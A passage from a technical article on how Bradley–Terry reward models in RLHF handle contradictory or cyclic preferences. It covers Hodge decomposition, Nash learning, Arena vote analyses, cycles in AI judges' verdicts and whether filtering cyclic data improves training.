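| Average difference in log ratings | 1.15 | 3 |
| Win-rate difference | 0.30 | 3 |

A plain average of the ratings disagrees with MRQE on four pairs. Jiang and colleagues prefer the win-rate version for its low cyclicity ratio and correctly say that it predicts the MRQE order better than the plain average does, but the version based on rating differences comes closer still, despite its much higher ratio. A ratio of 1.15 is impossible under the paper's definition, because the cyclic part can't be larger than the whole, so the other two ratios deserve some caution. The researchers left out the log odds, the edge value that corresponds to Bradley–Terry rewards, because it gave poor results on these data.

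They also used triangles to look for doubtful placements. For each edge of a triangle, they divided the cycle sum by three times the difference between the two films' scores. An absolute value above 1 means the cyclic effect on that pair is larger than the gap between their scores. Only two values, 3.6 and 4.1, exceeded 1, and both were for *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order also differed between methods. In the win-rate version, these films' scores differ by only about 0.004, so the two cycle sums are about 0.04 and 0.05 on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1. Because the films were nearly tied, a small contradiction was enough to put their order in doubt.

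## What reward does training produce when the comparisons contradict each other?

Even when comparisons contradict each other, Bradley–Terry training with unlimited votes settles on one reward, provided the comparison graph is connected and every true win rate lies strictly between 0% and 100%. That reward can't reproduce every win rate, but it comes as close as possible by a measure that depends on both what judges preferred and how often they compared each pair.

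### The closest Bradley–Terry reward

Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ the share of all comparisons that go to this pair. With unlimited votes, the average training loss per comparison is

$$\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\Big[H(p_{ij})+D\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)\Big],\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The entropy $H(p_{ij})$ measures how unpredictable the votes are, and it does not depend on the reward. The KL divergence $D$ is zero only if the predicted win rate equals the true one. Training therefore finds the reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over pairs weighted by how often they appear in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for any parametric class of reward functions, including neural networks.

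For a tabular reward, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives one equation per response:

$$\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j\rho_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The fitted reward thus predicts each response's total number of wins correctly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. When judges compare every pair equally often, a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate, and therefore a higher actual one. The rewards then rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues observed.

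*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But everyone prefers red to green, so red gets seven votes in total to blue's six, and Bradley–Terry training therefore gives red the highest reward.

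Pukdee and colleagues tested the KL result on synthetic data with 16 items. They built one set of preferences that follows a Bradley–Terry reward exactly and another that no reward can reproduce, but for which that same reward is the closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward moved closer to that reward in both cases, with the typical error falling from 0.24 to 0.10 for the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the second. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second.

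### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing proves that when all the log odds are small, the Bradley–Terry reward equals the weighted least-squares scores of the previous section, apart from an error that shrinks with the cube of the log odds. Training keeps the gradient part of the preferences and discards the cyclic part.

Discarding the cyclic part can change the order of the responses. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log odds are $e$ for A over B, $e$ for A over C and $5e$ for B over C, where $e$ is a small positive number. In each pair, most judges prefer the response with the higher true reward. Yet if judges compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are $8e/3$ for A, $10e/3$ for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A.

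The votes contain two estimates of the gap between A and B. The direct comparison puts A ahead by $e$. The route through C puts A ahead by $e-5e=-4e$, so it favours B. This route has two links, so with one vote on each link it counts as half a direct vote. If judges compare A with B $w$ times as often as each other pair, the fitted gap is the weighted average

$$r_A-r_B=\frac{w\cdot e+\tfrac12\cdot(-4e)}{w+\tfrac12}=\frac{(2w-4)\,e}{2w+1}.$$

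| Comparisons of A with B for each comparison of another pair | Fitted $r_A-r_B$ | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-4e$ | B |
| 1 | $-0.67e$ | B |
| 2 | 0 | tie |
| 5 | $0.55e$ | A |
| 20 | $0.88e$ | A |

The judges' preferences are the same in every row, so which response gets the highest reward depends only on the choice of comparisons. More votes in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty in the fitted rewards.

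The effect also occurs with larger log odds. With $e=0.4$, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. B's average win rate is 64%, against 60% for A, so B again gets the highest reward when judges compare every pair equally often. The exact fit gives B a reward 0.12 higher than A's and predicts that B wins 53% of votes against A, although it wins only 40%. With these log odds, A gets the highest reward once judges compare A with B about 1.4 times as often as each other pair.

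### Comparisons dominated by one response

Datasets can easily become unbalanced, for instance if most comparisons pit new responses against the same baseline. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this imbalance can make standard RLHF favor poor responses. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a sharpness $\kappa$. The goal is to maximize average utility across people.

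A milder version of one of their constructions has three responses, X, Y and Z, and $\kappa=5$. Their utilities are 0.2, 0 and 1 for 95% of people, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 5%. X has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.05 for Y, and wins 69% of direct votes against Y. But Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, 5.6% of the time compared with 4.2%, because the 5% strongly prefer Y to Z. If Z enters comparisons more than about 28 times as often as each of the others, the comparisons with Z outweigh the direct votes between X and Y, and Y gets a higher reward than X.

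This would do little harm if the policy could choose Z, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model almost never produces Z, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The policy must then choose mainly between X and Y, and it favours Y. The original construction is more extreme because its purpose is to show how bad the worst case can get. In practice, the risk is greatest when the policy chooses among responses that judges rarely compared with one another.

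Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about the Arena leaderboard, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and deliberately collects more votes on new and highly ranked language models. If preferences are partly cyclic, a language model's rank may depend in part on which others it was compared with.

### The price of a single score

The errors that remain after the best fit are the cyclic part. By the earlier rule that an error of $\delta$ adds about $\delta^2/8$ to the log loss near an even split, the approximate cost of using one score per response is

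$$\frac18\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\big(\ell^{\text{cyc}}_{ij}\big)^2.$$

In Xing's three-response example, the log odds sum to $5e$ around the loop A→B→C→A, and sampling the pairs equally spreads this sum evenly, with $5e/3$ on each edge. The contradiction therefore adds about $25e^2/72$ to the loss, or 0.056 at $e=0.4$. The exact value is 0.042, so the formula gives the right scale even when one of the win rates is 88%. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

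A reward model can rank responses wrongly with only a small increase in loss. At $e=0.1$, the formula gives an increase of 0.0035, which a test on held-out votes could easily miss, but B still ranks above A. The loss measures how well scores predict votes on an average pair, whereas training the policy requires scores that identify the best response.

### Unequal attention

Xing traces the contradiction in the example to the judges' attention. Borrowing from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it, he writes the log odds as

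$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+a_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward a judge would assign after careful thought, $a_{ij}\ge 0$ is the attention multiplier for the pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a tendency to pick the response shown first. The example has no defaults, and its multipliers are $e$ for A–B, $e/2$ for A–C and $5e$ for B–C. This could happen if B's advantage over C is easy to see, while A's advantages are in details that take effort to check.

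Unequal multipliers generally create a cyclic part, while equal ones only rescale the reward. But some distortions don't show up in the fit. If judges like familiar formatting, and this gives each response a fixed bonus $b_i$, then $\eta_{ij}=b_i-b_j$ and the fit is perfect. The learned reward then includes the bonus, so it can be wrong even when the votes are consistent.

Even unlimited labels can't separate these influences, because for any rewards and attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly. If judges have no defaults, we can learn the order of compared responses from the votes but not the gaps between their rewards, since any rewards that agree with every majority will fit. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 explain the votes on A, B and C, but so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0 if judges gave much less attention to A's advantage. The order was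 recoverable in this case, but Bradley–Terry training got it wrong because it treated every split vote as a measurement of the gap.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. The information one label gives about a reward gap is proportional to the square of the attention multiplier. Xing's lower bound implies that distinguishing a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels if the multiplier is 1, and at least 324 if it is 0.1. These counts assume that we know the multiplier. If we don't, an even split could mean that two responses are equally good or that judges missed a large difference.

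Response times might help tell these cases apart. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The sensitivity of their choices to the true difference in closeness varied sixfold between participants. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task tested perception rather than preference, so it is unknown whether response times would be as useful when people judge long answers.

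### Adding a cyclic component

If one score per response is too restrictive, a model can use more numbers. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, mentioned earlier, predicts the log odds as

$$\ell_{ij}=r_i-r_j+v_i^{\top}Mv_j,$$

where each $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 computed from the text, and $M$ changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses flips the sign of the last term. With two-dimensional vectors, this term can be the sine of the angle between them. Three responses placed 120 degrees apart then each beat the next with log odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time, which no set of scores could represent. The full model also adjusts the strength of the cyclic term to the prompt.

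RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the correct answer out of four. The hybrid model built on Gemma 2B scored 57.6% on it, compared with 55.9% for a Bradley–Terry model and 56.4% for the best purely vector-based model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid scored 70.95% and Bradley–Terry 70.10%.

These gains are weak evidence that the model has learned real cycles. The benchmark has known correct answers, so it doesn't test whether a model predicts cyclic preferences. Removing the length constraint from a larger version of the hybrid raised its score on Llama from 70.67% to 71.25%, a change nearly as large as the hybrid's whole advantage. The researchers also acknowledge that the cyclic component may be capturing some of the ordinary ranking. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51).

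A test on synthetic preferences used three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats all three. The hybrid learned both the cycle and that the fourth response beats the others, while the two-dimensional model without a separate score failed to learn the cycle.

A cyclic model doesn't give each response a single reward, so a developer choosing the best of 16 responses also needs a rule for turning pairwise predictions into a decision. A cyclic model also needs more data. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, study a broad class of tabular models, including cyclic ones, in which a few patterns explain most of the log odds. If judges compare random pairs and each response takes part in $m$ comparisons on average, the mean squared error in predicted win rates is of order $1/\sqrt m$ times a measure of the patterns' complexity. They prove that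 no method can improve on this order across the whole class.

When the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparison graph is well connected, the average squared error in the scores falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a tenfold increase in comparisons. The broader class needs about a hundredfold increase for the same reduction, although a model restricted to a single cyclic pattern might need less. When preferences are cyclic, extra data can't remove Bradley–Terry's error, and in Lee and Chen's simulations that error hardly changed as the datasets grew.

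Their tests on real data show both sides of this trade-off. For 1,958 players of the strategy game StarCraft II, where some tactics counter others, the cyclic model predicted 76.6% of held-out matches correctly and Bradley–Terry 71.3%. For 723 tennis players, Bradley–Terry did slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%. The StarCraft players had faced about 37 different opponents on average and the tennis players about 46, whereas most responses in RLHF data are compared with only one other. Any cycles that a model learns from RLHF data must therefore come from similarities between the texts.

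### Policies from a preference game

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, derives a policy from pairwise preferences without using a reward. It treats alignment as a game in which two policies each produce a response, and a policy wins when judges prefer its response. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. As in ordinary RLHF, KL penalties keep both policies close to the reference model.

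Without the penalties, if one response beats every other response by a majority (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium always produces it. In Xing's example, it produces A no matter how often judges compared each pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there is no Condorcet winner, the majority preferences must contain a cycle, but a winner can also exist when there is a cycle among the other responses.

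When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy chooses among several at random. In the original triangle, A beats B in 75% of votes, B beats C in 67%, and C beats A in 67%. The equilibrium policy produces A and B with probability 2/7 each and C with probability 3/7, and this mixture wins half the votes against any of the three. The Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes ranks A first.

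Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning protects against unbalanced sampling. At $\kappa=5$, it always achieves at least 39% of the highest average utility possible within the same KL limit. No method can guarantee a larger share when there are many responses and each person contributes one comparison. Standard RLHF has no comparable guarantee if some pairs are sampled more often than others. In the example with X, Y and Z, it chooses Y, which has only 26% of X's utility, whereas Nash learning favours X.

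The difference between Nash learning and RLHF depends on the size of the cyclic part. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the two methods produce the same policy if the log odds are exact differences of scores. If the cyclic part is small, Nash learning produces the RLHF policy plus a correction proportional to the cyclic part. The reward in this RLHF policy is a response's average log odds of being preferred to the reference model's responses, so it doesn't depend on which pairs the judges saw.

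Koriyama and Liang also object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, which a deployed language model doesn't face. Their alternative starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly moves to another response that people tend to prefer. It makes the same correction as Nash learning when the cyclic part is small.

Both methods require the pairwise preferences, which are hard to estimate when few pairs have been compared. For Bradley–Terry with a tabular reward, 99 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect 100 responses. Gölz and colleagues assume that each of the 4,950 possible pairs has some chance of being compared.

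A weaker condition can be enough. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains that data on the equilibrium policy and every deviation from it by a single player give a guarantee, while data on the equilibrium policy alone do not. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves a matching result for games with KL penalties, showing that the error in the learned policy depends only on the errors in these comparisons. If A is the Condorcet winner among 100 responses, the required pairs are the 99 that include A. But a developer would have to know the winner to collect them. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this a circularity problem and notes that the condition is hard to check in practice.

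### When standard training picks the majority winner

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend standard training. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, and they assume that every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one. Under this assumption, Bradley–Terry training ranks any Condorcet winner first and reproduces the majority ranking if there is one.

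With one label per pair, every win rate is 0% or 100%, so ranking responses by average win rate is the same as ranking them by how many other responses they beat. This is the Copeland rule, and it always puts a response that beats all the others first. But if a response never loses, the comparisons violate Ford's condition and its best-fitting reward is infinite. The penalty on squared scores described earlier makes the rewards finite and still orders them by number of wins.

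However, the guarantee applies to the labels, not to the people who give them. In Xing's example with $e=0.4$, suppose one randomly chosen judge labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 35% of the time, although most people prefer A to B. A reward model that pools such labels over many similar prompts would probably learn something close to the average win rates, which favour B. Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why RLHF works in practice, but they call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it results from the cost of labelling.

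When each pair has several labels, one proposal is to replace the votes with a single majority label before training. In Xing's example, this gives A two wins, B one and C none, which is the correct order. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, so the size of the reward gaps no longer reflects how strongly people agree. The method also needs a label for every pair.

Neither guarantee holds for a sparse graph. Suppose A beats B in A's only comparison, and B beats five other responses once each. With a penalty of $\lambda=1$, the fit gives B a higher reward (0.76) than A (0.55) because B has more wins, even though the only direct evidence favours A.

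Standard training can also contradict the majority ranking when the reward is computed from features that responses share, even if judges compare every pair equally often. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds this for rewards that are linear functions of features. Labeling each pair with the majority's choice restores the majority ranking when a linear reward can represent it, but Xiao and colleagues note that a linear reward can still rank one response below another that everyone likes less.

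## How cyclic are real human and AI judgments?

Cycles in real votes have several causes, and how developers should respond depends on the cause. Collecting more votes can remove a cycle that arose by chance, but not one that reflects a lasting disagreement between people.

### Where cycles come from

Suppose three responses are equally good and each pair gets one independent vote. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so chance alone produces a cycle 25% of the time. If the responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the figure is 13%. Under any Bradley–Terry reward, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, because the ratio of the two directions' probabilities is $e$ raised to the cycle sum, which is zero. If many repeated votes produce more cycles in one direction than in the other, chance alone does not explain them.

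Pooling can produce cycles without any randomness. In Condorcet's paradox, described earlier, three voters have the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, so each voter is consistent but the majorities form a cycle. Three thousand voters split evenly among these rankings would produce the same cycle.

A single judge who weighs several criteria can choose in a cycle, just as a group of voters can. This happens if the three rankings stand for accuracy, clarity and tone, and the judge picks whichever response wins on two of the three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds its synthetic cycles similarly, using a dataset that rates each response on four qualities. It picks three responses that each beat the next on a different quality. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of language models, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects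 of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The search covered all 20 ways to choose three of six measures, so the result shows that such cycles are easy to find but not that a typical trio of models forms one.

Presentation order can also create cycles. A judge who always picks the response shown first will produce a cycle in 25% of triples if the order is random for each pair, the same rate as choosing by coin toss. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes this bias, because the two answers then contradict each other.

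Uneven attention, the cause that Xing proposes, makes the reward gaps inconsistent but can't produce a majority cycle unless judges also have default preferences.

### Could one score per model explain the Arena votes?

A raw count of cycles mixes all these causes. It also depends on how many responses there are, how close they are in quality and how many votes each pair received. Xing's test, a parametric bootstrap, separates out the part due to chance. The test simulates votes many times from the fitted Bradley–Terry model to estimate how large the cyclic share tends to be when votes depend only on rewards and chance. The p-value is the fraction of simulated datasets with a cyclic share at least as large as the real one.

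Xing applied this test to 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the total, and pairs with few comparisons. This left the graph described earlier, with 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds. In 2,000 simulations the average was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The 4.2% share is hard to interpret without this baseline, because chance alone would have produced a share of about 58% if all 32 models had been equally good.

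The result depends somewhat on which votes count:

| Votes included | p-value |
|---|---|
| Decisive votes, at least 100 per pair | 0.008 |
| Decisive votes, at least 50 per pair | 0.046 |
| Decisive votes, at least 200 per pair | 0.008 |
| Ties as half a win each, same pairs | 0.06 |
| Ties as half a win each, with more sparsely compared pairs | not significant |

Counting ties as half wins pulls all the log odds towards zero, which may hide a real effect. But ties are real judgments, so the evidence against a single score is weaker than it appears in the first row.

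The misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, while the outcome of an evenly matched comparison carries one bit. Much of that loss is noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the total misfit, is 70.6, and chance alone would give about 43, one for each independent loop. The remainder corresponds to a loss of about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The largest cycle sum for any triangle is about 3 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many triangles.

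In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to look for the source of the misfit. They allowed the log odds between related models to be a multiple of the difference in their scores. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. In a smaller set of votes on newer models, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, respectively.

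Near-copies tie more often, but when judges do choose between them, the votes are less even. These results are hard to reconcile with Xing's account, because if limited attention were the main cause, near-copies should be hard to tell apart and the votes between them should be closer to even. Bakshi and colleagues instead suggest that judges compare similar answers on the few details that differ, so tastes that affect both answers equally cancel out.

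Correcting for related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard and moved no model by more than 8 points on Arena's rating scale. More flexible rating models that can represent cycles improved predictions of held-out votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse on pairs of models they had not seen.

None of this shows whether people's preferences among answers to one prompt are cyclic. Arena votes come from many people and prompts, and pooling prompts can create a contradiction that no single prompt contains. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half ask for prose, and models A, B and C have scores of 2, 0 and 0 on code and 0, 0 and −2 on prose. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% and A beats C 88%. Scores that fit the first two results predict 83% for the third. Bakshi and colleagues allowed separate scores for 20 topics and still found the effect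 of related models, but prompts within a topic can differ in many ways.

Testing individual prompts for contradictions requires several judges to compare several answers to each one. But if each judge only picks a favourite from the same four answers, no contradiction can appear. This is because when $a$ people choose A and $b$ choose B, the log odds between them are $\log a-\log b$, which is a difference of scores.

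### Cycles in AI judgments

AI judges are easier to test because they can compare every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. They used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Each judge compared answers from four trios of language models, seeing each pair of answers twice in each order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate for the trio most similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% for every trio, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.

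Later studies report rates from under 1% to 68%. The rates vary this much mostly because the studies count different things. The table also shows the rate a judge would have if it tossed a coin for each verdict.

| Judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triples of answers that form a cycle | 21–23% | 25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Triples of answers that form a cycle | 4–8% | 25% |
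| GPT-4o | Chains (A beats B, B beats C) in which C then beats A | 4.7% | 50% |
| Llama-4 | Chains in which C then beats A | 12.2% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Chains in which C then beats A | 15.3% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sets of four answers with at least one cycle | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sets of four answers with at least one cycle | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| JEV | Triples of statements that form a cycle | 0.8% | 25% |
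| Qwen2.5-Max | Answers in an inconsistent group, counting ties | 68% | nearly 100% |

The figures for GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions. Those for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from late 2025, come from *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which computed its "cycle incidence rate" on RewardBench 2. Sets with more than one good answer might produce more cycles.

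The 68% figure for Qwen2.5-Max comes from *ELSPR* by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025). They record a tie when a judge changes its verdict after the two answers swap places. They draw each preference as an arrow between answers, and each tie as arrows in both directions. If A beats B but C ties with both, the arrows lead from any answer to any other, so all three count as inconsistent. But C may lie between A and B, with differences too small for the judge to detect. The 68% therefore reflects indecision as well as cyclic preferences.

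*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports the most complete test of a single judge. The model JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triples formed a cycle. JEV was less consistent about the size of differences. If each response has a single score, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. A usually beat C in 98% of the triples tested, but only 80% met this stricter condition.

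Presentation order also affects JEV's verdicts most when pairs are close. Swapping two statements changed the winner in 11% of pairs when JEV gave its choice a probability between 50% and 70%, but in essentially none when the probability was above 95%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise finds that inconsistency occurs mostly in close pairs, and cites a study in which 85–90% of transitivity violations came from ties. Such cycles do little harm if the responses really are about equally good, because choosing any of them gives a result of similar quality.

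It's less clear that better models have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that the probability of a cycle fell as capability rose across 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions from Quora. Part of this trend came from weak models with a strong position bias. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and −0.25 on a set of work tasks, and the latter was not distinguishable from zero. The study cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* found no steady decline in cycles as capability rose.

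Some inconsistency remains after controlling for chance and order. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. They used four wordings of each question and presented each pair in both orders. Using a bootstrap like Xing's, but without assuming the logistic curve, they rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy ranking in nearly every case. They still found significant violations when they fixed the wording and order.

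They then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, in which each choice comes from one of up to five rankings. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect persistent mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. More samples from the same judge would not correct such an error.

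A mixture of rankings does not explain every violation of transitivity. Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, needed only one ranking in three of the four tasks, but its choices violated transitivity there too. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings.

### Do cycles become inevitable as responses multiply?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes at least three judges, whose strict rankings of all the responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely.

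Under impartial culture, the result follows from counting cycles in groups of three responses. Three judges can rank three responses in $6^3=216$ equally likely ways, of which 12 (5.6%) produce a cycle. If $n$ responses are divided into separate groups of three, a random ranking orders each group independently, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine responses, 44% for 30 and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also involve responses from different groups.

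The paper extends the theorem to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and a judge fills each place in the ranking by picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The extension requires the weights to stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

This extension limits what the theorem implies about rewards. In the Luce model, a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r_i=\log\lambda_i$, so a reward can represent the whole population's preferences perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel of judges is a noisy sample of that population. With enough judges, the majority would favor the response with the larger weight in any pair whose weights differ.

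A simulation in the same paper is more relevant to lasting disagreement. It randomly chooses what share of a population holds each of the six possible rankings of three responses, with every combination of shares equally likely. About 6% of these populations have a majority cycle, and adding voters would not remove the cycle.

Elections can test such assumptions on real people, because an election with no Condorcet winner and no ties must contain a cycle. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Elections without a Condorcet winner were thus far rarer than impartial culture predicts, probably because voters' political preferences share a common structure, such as a left–right order. But only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting site had a Condorcet winner.

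How often cycles occur seems to depend heavily on the subject of the vote. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that ranked cities did. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to at least one other, which implies a cycle.

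Impartial culture also describes language models on a leaderboard very poorly. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models and found no cycles in the average win rates among the 1,140 possible trios. Under impartial culture, even a panel of three judges would produce about 63 cycles. Answers sampled from a single policy may fit the theorem's assumptions better, since they can be similar in quality and few people judge them. The theorem would then mostly predict cycles among nearly equal answers, and these cycles either could be resolved with more judges or matter little.

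### Does removing cyclic data improve training?

*Voting with the Graph* provides the most direct evidence in favour. An AI judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and an algorithm ranks the responses in an order that agrees with most of the verdicts. It drops the verdicts that contradict this order, then sets each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way on 1,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts graded by an AI. They repeated each experiment five times.

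| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Keep all verdicts and use win rates | 51.6 |
| Remove verdicts at random | 51.6 |
| Reverse conflicting verdicts | 51.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Remove verdicts that contradict the best order | 52.9 |

The gain of 1.3 points over plain win rates is only about twice its standard error. When the judge compares every pair once, HodgeRank gives the same scores as win rates, apart from a scale factor that this training method removes. Only the handling of ties could make the rewards differ, yet HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher, so differences of this size may be largely chance.

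The researchers also simulated votes with random errors and found that 85% of the verdicts their method removed were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulation assumed one true ranking and independent errors, so every contradiction came from an error. The researchers acknowledge that their method may discard valid preferences when real judgments are cyclic.

Yu and colleagues instead filtered out about 20% of the verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max and trained a smaller AI judge on the rest. Their measure of inconsistency fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while removing a random 20% made little difference in their tests. Agreement with human judgments rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. This is unsurprising, since a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. A low cycle incidence rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Voting with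 the Graph*, the judge prompt that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) also had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), while the prompt that produced the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%).

Other filters use an outside standard rather than consistency alone. The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline of Liu and colleagues corrects or gives less weight to labels that conflict with a reward model trained on human-verified data. Agreement with human judgments on subjective questions was 84%, compared with 76% for human labels alone and 63% for AI labels alone. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) dropped preference pairs that an independent reward model ranked the other way, which improved DPO training on almost all benchmarks for two language models. These results support removing bad labels, but neither study isolates the effect of removing cycles. Both filters can also act on isolated pairs, where errors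 can't be detected by looking for cycles.

The case against filtering is clearest for questions of value. Chawla and colleagues applied their mixture model to human answers to the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected law-abiding and high-status people. An algorithm that keeps only the verdicts consistent with one order would discard much of the second group's view as error. Fitting one reward to all the votes would not preserve that view either, but keeping the votes would leave the data available for a model that can represent both groups.

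For an AI judge applying one set of criteria, filtering is a reasonable way to reduce noise, although the measured benefit is small. With human votes, developers would do better to first ask about the pairs in a cycle again, in both orders, and record who gave each answer. If people reverse their own verdicts, the cycle probably came from noise or presentation order. If each person repeats the same answers but different people disagree, removing the cycle would discard a real difference of opinion.

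## Does the graph still matter when a neural network generalises between responses?

Most reward-model datasets consist of isolated edges, so a tabular reward would be nearly useless. Yet neural reward models predict votes on pairs that were not in their training data. For example, Pukdee and colleagues trained a single linear layer on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers to general instructions, and it ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly.

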